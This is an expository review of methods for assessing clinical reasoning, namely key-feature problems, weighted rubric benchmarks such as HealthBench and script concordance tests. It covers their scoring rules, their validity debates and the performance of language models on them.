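There is also some evidence that key-feature problems measure more than ordinary exam questions do. *Design and implementation of virtual patients for learning of clinical reasoning* compared them with case-based, single-best-answer multiple-choice questions. For an hour of testing, reliability was 0.84 for key-feature problems and 0.79 for the multiple-choice questions. Key-feature scores had a correlation of 0.54 with OSCE results, compared with 0.41 for multiple-choice scores. The advantage is modest, but it suggests that marking a few important decisions loses little of what a longer list would capture about a student's competence.

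### Checking what the rationale adds

Graders judging a rationale need a way to penalise false statements. MedR-Bench does this by scoring factuality separately from completeness. Completeness measures whether the rationale contains the steps in a reference, and factuality measures whether the model's steps are correct. A third score, efficiency, measures how many of the steps add something new and relevant.

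*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) introduced MedR-Bench and tested five reasoning models on it. The researchers took 1,453 cases from published case reports and used GPT-4o to reorganise them. Jiang and colleagues report that 957 of the cases cover diagnosis and 496 cover treatment. Nearly 90% of the models' reasoning steps were correct, but the models often left out critical ones, and a coverage score alone would have shown only these omissions.

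Having two scores also helps with V. R would score high on both completeness and factuality, F would score low on both, and V would score high on factuality but low on completeness. V's low completeness doesn't show whether it left out something important or took another route. This is a particular problem with case reports, because their authors write them after they know the diagnosis and often present one tidy path to it. But the two scores would at least show a team that V differs from F, and the team could ask a specialist to read V.

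Definitions of factuality can also be too narrow. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,050 samples of long professional writing from nine domains, including law, chemistry and medicine. Experts designed or validated a checklist for each task. For every item, a language model extracts the relevant content from the response and from an expert's reference text, and a judge checks whether each extract contains the other. Recall is the share of items on which the response contains what the reference says, and precision is the share on which the reference contains what the response says.

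Suppose one item is "evidence for a clot". R's evidence is the surgery and the calf, and V's is the low oxygen and clear lungs. Neither contains the other, so V scores 0 on both precision and recall, although everything it claims may be true. This precision score measures agreement with the reference, whereas factuality in MedR-Bench measures whether the steps are correct.

The best model in *ExpertLongBench* had an average F1 of only 26.8 out of 100, yet the models wrote something relevant to more than 67% of the checklist items. Coverage in this loose sense correlated positively but weakly with F1 on most tasks, and negatively on summaries of companies' environmental and social reports. Ruan and colleagues warn that such text can look complete and reliable while being wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably be more accurate, but the study shows why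 the wording of an item matters. F addresses the item "how surgery affects the chance of a clot" but gets the effect backwards. A grader who looks only for the topic would give it credit, so the item should state the claim itself, "surgery raises the chance of a clot".

### Giving the steps different weights

Experts can also keep a long list and give more points to the important items. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped to build it. The criteria are specific to each conversation. A grader decides which ones a response meets, and the score is

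score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

Jiang and colleagues note that criteria for harmful content can have negative weights, so a bad statement can subtract from the points earned by good ones. They also caution that HealthBench mainly measures answer quality, including communication, so a high score only partly reflects reasoning.

When HealthBench came out, the best model scored 0.60 overall and 0.32 on a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. Averages like these can hide failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance was a third lower, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

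Ismail and colleagues used weighted criteria to study this kind of failure in newer models. Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios and an ideal answer to each. The team turned the answers into 184 criteria, weighted from 1 for trivial to 5 for critical, and a second clinician reviewed them. On average, GPT 5.4 scored 0.38, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37.

| Weight | Number of criteria | Share met by each of the three models |
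|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80% to 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27% to 45% |
| 4 | 21 | 24% to 38% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32% to 42% |

Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority, in which models get trivial things right and critical things wrong. The table only partly supports that. The models met critical criteria about as often as criteria with a weight of 3 or 4, so the contrast depends on ten trivial items. The models also did very well on the 13 criteria for style and following instructions, which probably included some of the trivial items. A safer conclusion is that the models were much better at presentation than at clinical content.

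The scores are low partly because the researchers kept a scenario only if the three models averaged below 0.60 on it. Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 were not met by any model, but 33 of those 55 came from a single scenario, about a woman pregnant with twins who had severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. In the other four scenarios, 22 of the 70 critical criteria were not met by any model, which is still a lot of important omissions for three leading models.

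Some of them look like real failures of reasoning. In one scenario, a blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which counted against the fluid overload the patient had come in with. None of the three models used this, and all of them stuck with the diagnosis made on admission.

The central criterion in the pre-eclampsia scenario is more debatable. It required the response to describe labetalol, a blood pressure drug that can narrow the airways, as a relative contraindication in asthma, meaning doctors should weigh its benefits against its risks. The models presented the drug as simply contraindicated, and the experts marked this as a miss. Ismail and colleagues cite a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received labetalol by drip or injection during their hospital stay for the birth, so many doctors use it. But the drug's US label lists bronchial asthma as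 a contraindication without qualification, and a careful doctor could have written what the models wrote. Giving an item the highest weight increases the penalty for disagreeing with the experts, whether or not they are right.

### Lists that allow for other routes

Experts can write a list so that V passes and F doesn't. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* recommends giving credit to alternative routes if they cover the same required decisions or offer a defensible equivalent. Nobody has yet tested how well that rubric works, but the idea is easy to apply to the running case. A list worth 5 points might have these items:

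- Any of the following reasons (3 points): surgery or the swollen calf raises the chance of a clot; or clear lungs leave her low oxygen unexplained.
- The patient needs a test that can rule out a clot (2 points).
- Prohibited (minus 3 points): surgery or a swollen calf makes a clot less likely.

R and V each score 5. F gets 2 points for ordering the scan and loses 3 for its false premise, so it scores 0 if negative scores aren't allowed. This is the first list on which both R and V score above F.

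W gets only 2 because its reason, that missing a clot could kill her and the scan carries little risk, isn't among the alternatives. The experts can add it, but as with a set of reference texts, they can't think of every good reason in advance. They could instead end the first item with "or another reason that a specialist would accept". This would cover W's reason, but the grader would then need enough medical knowledge to decide what a specialist would accept. The quality of an open-ended item therefore depends on the grader, and GPT-4o-mini was far too generous when it had to decide for itself which steps a question needed.

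Prohibited items have the same limitation. They catch only the errors that experts expect, such as F's, so a separate factuality check is needed for the rest.

Weights alone may also penalize a dangerous omission too little. In the largest of Ismail and colleagues' scenarios, a cardiac arrest during brain surgery, 30 of the 62 criteria were critical. Missing one critical criterion would lower a model's score by less than 3%, even if the omission could kill the patient. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend a safety cap, which limits the total score no matter how many points the other items earn. If the list for the breathless patient had another 15 points for describing her condition and treating her low oxygen, a rationale that diagnosed pneumonia and never considered a clot could score 15 out of 20. With a cap, experts could limit that score to 5.

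A cap lets one yes-or-no judgement decide most of the score, so it makes sense only where experts agree that omitting the step is dangerous. Almost any doctor would accept a cap for failing to consider a clot in this patient, but a cap on the labetalol criterion would penalise reasoning that agrees with the drug's label.

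## Scoring by agreement with a panel of experts: the script concordance test

Doctors who disagree about labetalol may all be competent, which is hard to allow for when scoring against a list of required steps. In the script concordance test (SCT), examinees judge how a new piece of information changes a hypothesis. Each answer earns credit according to how many members of an expert panel chose it, so more than one answer can earn credit. Bernard Charlin, a surgeon at the University of Montreal, and colleagues described the test in 2000. Medical schools in several countries have used it since, sometimes in examinations that students must pass.

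Examinees taking the SCT choose a number and write no rationale, so a computer can mark the test and researchers can easily give it to language models. The test is still relevant to judging rationales because it is one of the best-studied attempts to score reasoning on questions where experts disagree, and most of its problems would also affect a panel that voted on rationales.

### One finding at a time

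Each question has a hypothesis, a new finding, and a scale on which the examinee marks what the finding does to the hypothesis. For the woman who becomes breathless after surgery, the questions might be:

| If you were thinking of | and then you find | this diagnosis becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | One calf is swollen | −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2 |
| Pneumonia | The chest X-ray shows clear lungs | −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2 |
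| A panic attack | Her blood oxygen is low | −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2 |

*Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013), a guide for people who write these tests, recommends labels for the scale. For a diagnosis, −2 means excluded or nearly so, −1 means less likely, 0 means the finding makes no difference, +1 means more likely, and +2 means certain or nearly so. Examinees should treat each question separately, so they should ignore the swollen calf when they answer the second question.

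Someone who reasons as in F would answer −1 to the first question and lose most or all of the credit, even though the scan ordered in F was right. V never mentions the calf, but its writer can still answer +1. Every examinee judges the same findings, so it doesn't matter which ones they would have used to justify the scan.

Questions can also be about tests and treatments. In an example from *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008), the hypothesis is that a CT scan would be useful for an elderly patient with a suspected embolism, and the new finding is that the patient's kidneys have been working slightly less well than normal. The dye used in the scan could damage the kidneys further, but the scan could confirm or rule out the embolism. Two doctors who agree on all the facts might still weigh that risk against that benefit differently.

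The scale's labels need careful wording so that they describe how much a finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis. For diagnostic questions, Fournier and colleagues suggest "unlikely" for −1 and "more likely" for +1, with "very unlikely" and "very likely" at the ends. Most of these labels instead describe how likely the diagnosis is after the finding. In the made-up figures used earlier, surgery and a swollen calf raise the chance of a clot from 10% to 40%. A clot is then more likely than before but still less likely than not, so an examinee could defend either +1 or −1. The guide's scale has a milder form of this problem, because its middle labels describe a change and its end labels describe a final state.

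### Illness scripts

The test takes its name from illness scripts. According to script theory, doctors store what they know about a disease as a network that links its causes, typical symptoms and treatment. A few early signs bring the relevant scripts to mind, and doctors compare each new finding with what those scripts lead them to expect. Lubarsky and colleagues give the example of a young woman with a severe headache on one side. The doctor thinks of migraine and expects nausea and sensitivity to light. If she also has a fever and a stiff neck, which don't fit migraine, the doctor thinks of meningitis.

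An SCT question is meant to capture one such comparison. If scripts improve with experience, people with better scripts should interpret findings more like experienced doctors, so their answers should agree more often with the panel's.

The examinee doesn't have to think of the hypothesis or decide what to look for, because the question supplies both. An SCT therefore tests only the interpretation of data, which is why the guide itself calls it misleading, in a sense, to say that the test evaluates clinical reasoning.

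### Building the test and choosing the panel

Fournier and colleagues advise writers to start from ordinary cases they have seen recently that left some room for doubt. The writers then list the diagnoses or treatments they considered and the findings that would help decide between them. Some of these findings should make little or no difference, so that 0 is sometimes the best answer. About 25 cases with three questions each usually give an alpha of 0.75 to 0.80, and most people finish the test in little more than an hour.

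Experienced doctors then take the test independently, under the same conditions as the examinees, and their answers become the scoring key. Research cited in the guide suggests that an important examination needs at least 15 panellists, that going above 20 adds little, and that reliability may suffer with fewer than 10. There is no agreed definition of an expert, so the guide suggests choosing panellists by certification, years of practice or reputation.

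Test writers review the panel's answers before choosing the final questions. If all the panellists agree, the question works like a multiple-choice question, and if their answers spread evenly over the scale, it is probably ambiguous. Ideally, the answers vary somewhat around one favourite. Writers may also drop questions on which strong examinees do no better than weak ones. In published studies, these checks removed about a quarter of the questions on average.

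Writing such a test can take considerable work. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* (Duggan and Charlin, 2012) describes an examination at the University of Adelaide for which staff wrote 832 questions over about nine months. Reviewers considered 436 suitable for students, and the final examination had 158.

### From votes to marks

The panel's most common answer is the modal answer, and it earns full credit. For any other answer,

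credit = (panellists who chose that answer) / (panellists who chose the modal answer)

Suppose 15 doctors answer the question about the swollen calf like this:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Credit | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.375 |

An examinee's test score is the average credit per question, multiplied by 100. Panellists usually average around 80, because even experts don't always choose the panel's most common answer.

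F's mistake earns an eighth of a mark here because one panellist made it too. Guessing also earns a higher average score than on an ordinary exam. Picking one of the five answers at random earns an average of 15 / (5 × 8) = 0.375 on this question, compared with 0.2 on a multiple-choice question with five options. This average rises as the panel disagrees more. If three panellists had chosen each answer, every answer would earn full marks.

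### Scores and experience

Most of the evidence for the SCT comes from comparing people with different amounts of training. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2011 review, also led by Lubarsky, that sorted the evidence under the five headings derived from Messick. The review found moderate to strong support under several headings but only weak support for response process, or whether examinees do what the designers intended.

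One of the better examples is a test of radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave it to 155 people in Quebec and reported the results in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*. Medical students averaged 51.6, residents 71.2 and specialists 76.7. Alpha was 0.90 after the researchers removed 20 of the 90 questions because they correlated poorly with the total. Choosing the questions and calculating alpha from the same answers makes a test look somewhat more reliable than it would be with new examinees.

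The specialists had an advantage because they were also the panel, so their own answers counted towards the key. With 42 of them, this can't have mattered much, but the researchers also raised the group's average by leaving out three specialists with unusually low scores. The students had little chance to do well, since only four had any clinical experience in the field. A better comparison is between junior and senior residents, who had no part in setting the key. The juniors averaged 68.9 and the seniors 76.5, which suggests that the test detects something that grows with training.

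Differences are smaller in general medicine. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2019), in *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, gave 40 questions to 105 final-year students, 19 junior doctors training in general practice and 13 experienced general practitioners. Their average scores were 64.9, 68.4 and 70.4, and only the difference between the students and the experienced general practitioners was statistically significant. The panel of 17 specialists averaged 79.4. The experienced general practitioners scored closer to the students than to the panel, perhaps because specialists share habits of judgement that a good general practitioner doesn't need.

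Wan and colleagues also followed five cohorts of students over a year, and their average score rose from 64.0 to 68.9. Some of that gain could come from practice with an unfamiliar format. At Adelaide, fifth-year students averaged 68.6 and sixth-years only 63.6 on the same paper. The 23 sixth-years were volunteers with nothing at stake, while the fifth-years had prepared for an exam that counted. Preparation and motivation may therefore affect scores about as much as a year of clinical training does.

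In a French study, *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020) tested 935 students on cardiology and emergency medicine. They found no detectable difference in scores between students who had done placements in these departments and those who hadn't. But the test had only 30 questions and its alpha was between 0.43 and 0.53, so it may have been too imprecise to show a small benefit from experience.

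It is also unclear whether the SCT measures something distinct from factual knowledge. At Adelaide, SCT scores correlated at 0.5 with scores on a multiple-choice exam. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, found almost no correlation among 56 German students tested on severe abdominal pain. *A Psychometric Evaluation of Script Concordance Tests for Measuring Clinical Reasoning* analysed two larger sets, of 522 and 1,040 scores. Both tests separated people by level of training, but the pattern of answers didn't fit a single underlying ability. That is not very surprising, given Norman's finding that success on one clinical problem is a weak predictor of success on the next.

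### Do examinees reason as the theory assumes?

A high score should come from comparing the finding with a script. One experiment described in the 2018 paper by Lubarsky and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that people make this comparison. They answered faster when a finding was very typical of the diagnosis or incompatible with it than when it was just unusual, as expected if they were checking it against a stored pattern. But Kreiter (2012), in *The response process validity of a script concordance test item*, objected that there was no firm evidence of a clear link between what examinees do and the skill the test is supposed to measure.

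Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020) looked for that link in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*. They had 209 medical students write down their reasons for each answer, and Wan then compared those reasons with the experts'.

| Credit for the answer | Number of answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,679 | Correct in 99.6% |
| Partial | 700 | Correct in 99.4% |
| None | 315 | Faulty in 99.0% |

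These rates are very high. In the Dutch hospital records, 63% of correct diagnoses came with at least one fault in the reasoning, whereas here only 10 of the 2,379 answers that earned credit did. An SCT question covers a single step, which leaves less room for a fault, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The coding may explain some of it. One person coded everything, with the students' answers and explanations in the same spreadsheet, and the paper reports no check by a second coder. A student who chooses +1 will normally explain why the diagnosis is more likely, and that explanation will tend to resemble those of experts who also chose +1. The researchers had also changed or removed any question that badly split the panel, which left fewer questions where a student might reason well and still disagree with the experts.

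The paper's example suggests that the coding missed some sound reasoning. One question was whether an endoscopy, a camera examination of the stomach, becomes less appropriate if antacids relieve a man's stomach pain. Most experts said it becomes much less appropriate. A "significant number" of students assumed that the pain had persisted or come back, so they answered that the endoscopy was more appropriate and got no credit. Wan and colleagues classed these answers as correct reasoning without credit, yet they count only three answers in that category across all 38 questions.

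They also cite a six-case study by Power and colleagues, in which paediatric trainees sometimes gave good answers for bad reasons and poor answers for good ones. Wan and colleagues have shown that, on fairly clear questions, students' explanations usually agree with the numbers they choose. On harder questions, the rate of lucky or unlucky answers is probably well above 1%.

### Answering 0 to everything

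The most damaging criticism came from Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*. They reanalysed an earlier test and found that examinees could greatly increase their scores by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who took the test.

A small invented test shows how this can happen. It has ten questions and a panel of 15:

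| Number of questions | Votes from −2 to +2 | Credit for 0 | Credit for +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1, 3, 8, 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 3, 1, 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 7, 3, 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 4, 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

Answering 0 to every question scores 53.5, while answering +2 to every question scores 26. Because 0 is next to both −1 and +1, it gets partial credit whichever way the panel leans. An answer of +2 gets little or no credit unless the panel leans towards it.

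The same test penalises people who prefer extreme ratings. Suppose two examinees always know whether a finding counts for or against the diagnosis or makes no difference. If one uses only −1, 0 and +1 and the other uses only −2, 0 and +2, the first scores 94 and the second 62.5, mostly because they use the scale differently. Lineberry and colleagues warned that this could bias the test against candidates who are more willing to choose the extremes.

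They also objected that partial credit makes the scoring key logically inconsistent. In the question about the calf, for example, the key gives credit for both "more likely" and "less likely". Their other objection was that reliability studies had relied on alpha, which doesn't measure how much scores would change with another panel or if the same people retook the test. They concluded that "aggregate scoring of SCTs cannot be recommended".

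### The reply

The test that Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed had a panel of eight, below the minimum of 10 that SCT researchers consider reasonable. Lubarsky and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in 2018 on three tests with panels of 42, 16 and 21.

| Test | Average of actual examinees | Random guessing | All 0 | All 0 compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 51.6 (students), 71.2 (residents) | 35.8 | 52.2 | 0.7 standard deviations below |
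| Neurology | 63.6 (students), 70.3 (residents) | 35.9 | 53.2 | 1.7 below |
| General surgery | 68.1 (residents) | 42.6 | 51.7 | 2.2 below |

Answering 0 throughout no longer beats most examinees. In radiation oncology it scores about the same as the average student, but Lambert and colleagues' lowest-scoring resident scored slightly higher, at 53.2. So the original result depended partly on the test or its small panel. But someone who hasn't read the questions can still score more than 50 on all three tests, and a larger panel doesn't remove this problem.

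Whether 50 points is enough to pass depends on the pass mark. The guide mentions a pass mark two standard deviations below the panel's average, which would be 64 in radiation oncology. Adelaide used four standard deviations for its students, which would lower the radiation oncology pass mark to 52.1. Someone who answered 0 throughout would then pass by 0.1 points.

Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that anyone had done this. Between 22% and 31% of the answers in each group were 0, and panellists chose it about as often as students. But Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, points out that examinees are more likely to choose 0 only when they don't know the answer. Someone who knows half the material in the radiation oncology test and averages 80 on those questions would score about 66 overall by answering 0 to the rest, compared with 58 by guessing at random. This gain of about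 8 points is as large as the difference between junior and senior residents.

One remedy is to include fewer questions with 0 as the modal answer. Lubarsky and colleagues tried this on the 90-question version of the radiation oncology test, which had 22 such questions. When only six remained, answering 0 to every question gave a score 2.1 standard deviations below the average instead of 0.9, and alpha fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. But this change makes it harder to cover the subject, and it removes most of the questions that show whether someone can recognise an irrelevant finding. Custers adds that students would soon learn that 0 is rarely the best answer and avoid it.

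See and colleagues dealt with the avoidance of extremes by increasing the number of questions whose modal answer was −2 or +2, so that they made up half of the test. That may be difficult, because experts avoid the extremes too. In the French study, only 17% of the panellists' answers were −2 or +2, despite an attempt to balance the questions.

The French study also provides some of the evidence on panels that Lineberry and colleagues said was missing. Peyrony and colleagues scored the same students against different panels of 20. The median score was 69.1 with a panel of residents, 67.1 with less experienced specialists and 65.4 with more experienced ones. They regard these differences as small, which is true for comparing groups, but individual students' scores can change more. When the more experienced specialists replaced the residents, most students' scores changed by between a loss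 of 11.5 points and a gain of 4, which could easily affect whether someone passes.

### When a panellist is wrong

A larger panel makes the votes more stable, but partial credit makes sense only if the minority answers are defensible. One question at Adelaide asked whether, in a suspected pulmonary embolism, a ventilation-perfusion scan, which compares the flow of air and blood in the lungs, becomes more or less useful if the chest X-ray shows areas of collapsed lung. The scan is less accurate in that situation, and the local standard was a CT scan. Some panellists didn't know this. If Duggan and Charlin had kept the question, an unacceptable answer could have earned up to 0.87 of a mark.

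They noticed the problem because the panel had split into two camps. If most panellists had agreed and only a few had voted mistakenly, the votes would have looked like the ideal pattern. Some wrong votes are also slips. Panellists at Adelaide reported accidentally choosing the opposite end of the scale from the one they meant, so Duggan and Charlin deleted any answer that was far from the rest and given by only one panellist.

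Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019), in *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, asked 10 Argentine gastroenterologists, who had been the panel for an existing test, to answer 15 of its cases again nine months later. The experts' agreement with their own earlier answers was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.33 (the weighting treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones). When they saw their colleagues' reasons, they changed their preferred answer 20% of the time.

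Some of the disagreement was legitimate, because the experts considered what was available where they worked. But in 20% of instances they wouldn't normally have considered the proposed action, and in 36% they would have collected more information first. Even when a group of experts agreed on the effect of the new finding, they usually disagreed about how suitable the action had been before it. Two doctors can therefore choose the same number but view the patient quite differently. Wan and colleagues replied in their 2020 paper that these were complex and controversial postgraduate cases, and that simpler ones would produce less variation. That is plausible, but a test of reasoning under uncertainty needs some cases on which experts differ.

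Panellists can also choose a number that doesn't match their own reasoning. Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne (2026), in *Script concordance test issues*, had 16 physiotherapists justify each of their answers to 21 questions. Of the 336 answers, 37 (11%) didn't clearly fit the justification. The evidence of a mismatch was weak for 20 of these, often because the justification was incomplete, and firmer for the other 17 (5%). A statistical check for unexpected answers flagged 11 answers, but only three of them were among the 37, and none were among the six clearest mismatches. One panellist's justifications fit the answers but seemed to rest on mistaken ideas about five of the questions, and two researchers independently judged those answers invalid.

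Custers considers the method a mild form of the fallacy that whatever most people believe is true. Panellists in an ordinary SCT never have to explain their answers, so a student who sides with the minority can't find out why they lost marks. Custers also questions whether it is fair for students to lose marks for an answer some experts gave, and would keep the SCT out of high-stakes examinations. It could still be useful in teaching, for instance as a contest over which student thinks most like an experienced doctor.

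Custers's objection is strongest for diagnostic questions about whether a finding makes a disease more or less likely. Studies of patients can in principle answer these questions, so if two panellists disagree about the direction for the same patient, at least one is wrong. Panellists who differ only between +1 and +2 may just be using words differently. The objection is weaker for questions about treatment, because experts can agree on the chances and still disagree about which risks are worth taking, as in the example of the patient with weak kidneys.

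The panel can be wrong even when most of its members choose 0. Custers notes that a finding with no direct bearing on one diagnosis may make a rival less likely, which makes the first more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. V's writer reasons this way from the clear X-ray. If most of the panel considered only whether clear lungs are typical of a clot, they might choose 0, and V's writer would lose marks for also considering pneumonia.

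### Other scoring rules

Researchers have proposed several other ways to turn the panel's votes into marks. The simplest gives credit only for the modal answer. A three-point scale merges −2 with −1 and +1 with +2 before applying the usual rule. Distance scoring gives more credit the closer an answer is to the modal answer or to the panel's average:

credit = 1 − |answer − modal answer or average| / 4

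The votes on the swollen calf have an average of 13/15, or 0.87, and produce these credits:

| Rule | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 0 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Modal answer only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three-point scale | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from modal answer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Distance from average | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

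Counting only the modal answer removes the partial credit that F gets, but it turns the SCT into a test with one correct answer. Goos and colleagues found this rule the least reliable of the five they compared, with an alpha of 0.68.

With a three-point scale, examinees no longer lose marks for preferring strong words. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* reports that Lineberry and colleagues recommend such a scale. But random guessing earns higher scores on it, between 44 and 54 in Lubarsky and colleagues' three tests, compared with 36 to 43 on the usual scale. *A Psychometric Evaluation of Script Concordance Tests for Measuring Clinical Reasoning* also found three-point scoring less reliable, although it still separated levels of training.

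Distance scoring was slightly more reliable than the usual rule in the German study, with an alpha of 0.77 for distance from the modal answer and 0.79 for distance from the average, compared with 0.75. But someone who answers 0 throughout gets at least half a mark on every question, because no modal answer is more than two points from 0. Everyone else's raw scores go up too, and Goos and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the experts averaged 80, but the middle answer, 0, is still the safest. They also tested a rule that averages the usual credit with the credit for distance from the modal answer. It ranked students almost exactly as the usual rule did, with a correlation of 0.99.

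The usual rule is still used. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, for instance, built its key from the votes of 13 geriatricians and describes the resulting scores as agreement with expert opinion, not with an external standard. This interpretation is more modest than "clinical reasoning ability" and easier to defend.

None of the scoring rules can correct a mistaken panel. Suppose the 15 panellists had split eight to seven between +1 and −1 on the ventilation-perfusion scan. The usual rule and the three-point scale would both give the minority answer 0.875. If only the most common answer counted, one panellist's change of mind could decide which answer got all the credit. Scoring by distance from the average would give the most credit to 0, which no panellist had chosen. Duggan and Charlin found out which answer was acceptable only by going back to the question and examining why the experts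 had disagreed.

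## Script concordance tests given to AI models

Researchers can give an SCT to a language model almost unchanged. The model may write out its reasoning before it picks a number, but only the number is scored. A model that answers +1 to the question about the swollen calf gets full credit whether its explanation is as good as R or makes no sense.

### The 750-question benchmark

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, led the best-known of these studies, a February 2025 preprint titled *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* It draws 750 questions from ten tests, written in several countries for different specialties. Nine of the ten had never been public, so the models had probably not seen them in training. McCoy's team compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully trained doctors).

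The preprint covers four models, and the journal version, published in *NEJM AI* in October 2025, covers ten. PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, gives the scores of five.

| Model | Preprint, February 2025 | Journal version, October 2025 (five of ten models) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% | |
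| o1-preview | 58.5% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | | 55.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | | 52.1% |

These scores are much lower than the same models' results on multiple-choice exams, but the two aren't directly comparable because even panellists usually average only about 80 on an SCT. Comparing the models with people is more informative. The models matched or beat the students on several of the ten tests but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The lowest score, 52.1, is about what someone would get by answering 0 to every question on the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues reanalysed. McCoy's tests have different questions and panels, so answering 0 throughout could score higher or lower on them.

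Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than expected. o1-preview usually does better than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on medical benchmarks, but here it scored about 5 points lower. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step might make it less flexible under uncertainty. That can't be a general rule, because o3 is also a reasoning model and had the highest score.

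The benchmark's public part has 174 questions. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran it as one of 30 benchmarks on 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025. The paper ranks the models by how often each one beats the others across many benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the tasks with checkable answers, which include the SCT, but a model could rank first on those tasks overall and still do badly on the SCT.

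### Too many strong answers

McCoy's team also found that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, which the team called "striking overconfidence". According to a news report, ICT Health's *Study* (2025), the models had particular trouble with red herrings. They tried to explain why these irrelevant facts mattered, while experienced doctors quickly ignore them.

Another study tested whether prompting affects this. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, the public SCT questions and MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. They asked for answers with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the step-by-step prompts told the model to use doctors' strategies.

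| Test | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 86.4% | 93.0% |
| SCT, public questions | 77.7% | 74.7% |

The 3-point fall on the SCT was not statistically significant. The preprint gives a margin of about 1.2 points for a score on 750 questions, which would be about 2.5 points on 174, so a fall of this size could easily be chance. These figures also don't show that GPT-4.1 is better than o3, because o3 answered all 750 questions and the public ones may be easier or more familiar from training.

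With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4.1 overestimated the effect of new information and chose −2 and +2 more often. The researchers also sampled several answers and kept the most common one, which removes random slips. This raised the step-by-step score on MedQA but made no real difference on the SCT, so random slips probably don't fully explain the model's disagreement with the panel.

The researchers describe this as overconfidence too, yet they found that calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) improved on both tests with step-by-step prompting. "Overconfidence" can mean that a model reports too large an update, or that it is too sure its answer is correct. A model can do one without the other, for example by answering +2 while reporting only a 50% chance of agreeing with the panel.

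The same study examined the written reasoning and found that GPT-4.1 could choose strategies that suited the case. Using good strategies did not lead to a better SCT score, which is another reason to assess the judgement and the rationale separately.

### Overconfidence or response style

The simplest explanation for the strong answers is that models give new evidence too much weight. But Lineberry and colleagues had warned that an SCT penalises people who favour strong ratings, even if they know which way every finding points. Applying this to models is only an inference, but the arithmetic shows that the effect could be large.

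On the calf question, +1 earns full credit and +2 earns 0.375. Suppose a model always identifies the panel's most popular answer, but on a fifth of the questions it writes +2 for +1 or −2 for −1. If the panel's votes on those questions are split as they were on the calf question, the model loses 12.5 points. That is about the difference between o3's score of 67.8 and the panellists' usual average of 80.

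The labels on the scale could add to the problem. A rating of +2 fairly describes a rise in the chance of a clot from 10% to 40% if it means "much more likely", but is clearly wrong if it means "certain or nearly so". Doctors may share a habit of saving the ends of the scale for rare cases, as the French panellists seemed to, while a model can rely only on the wording of the prompt.

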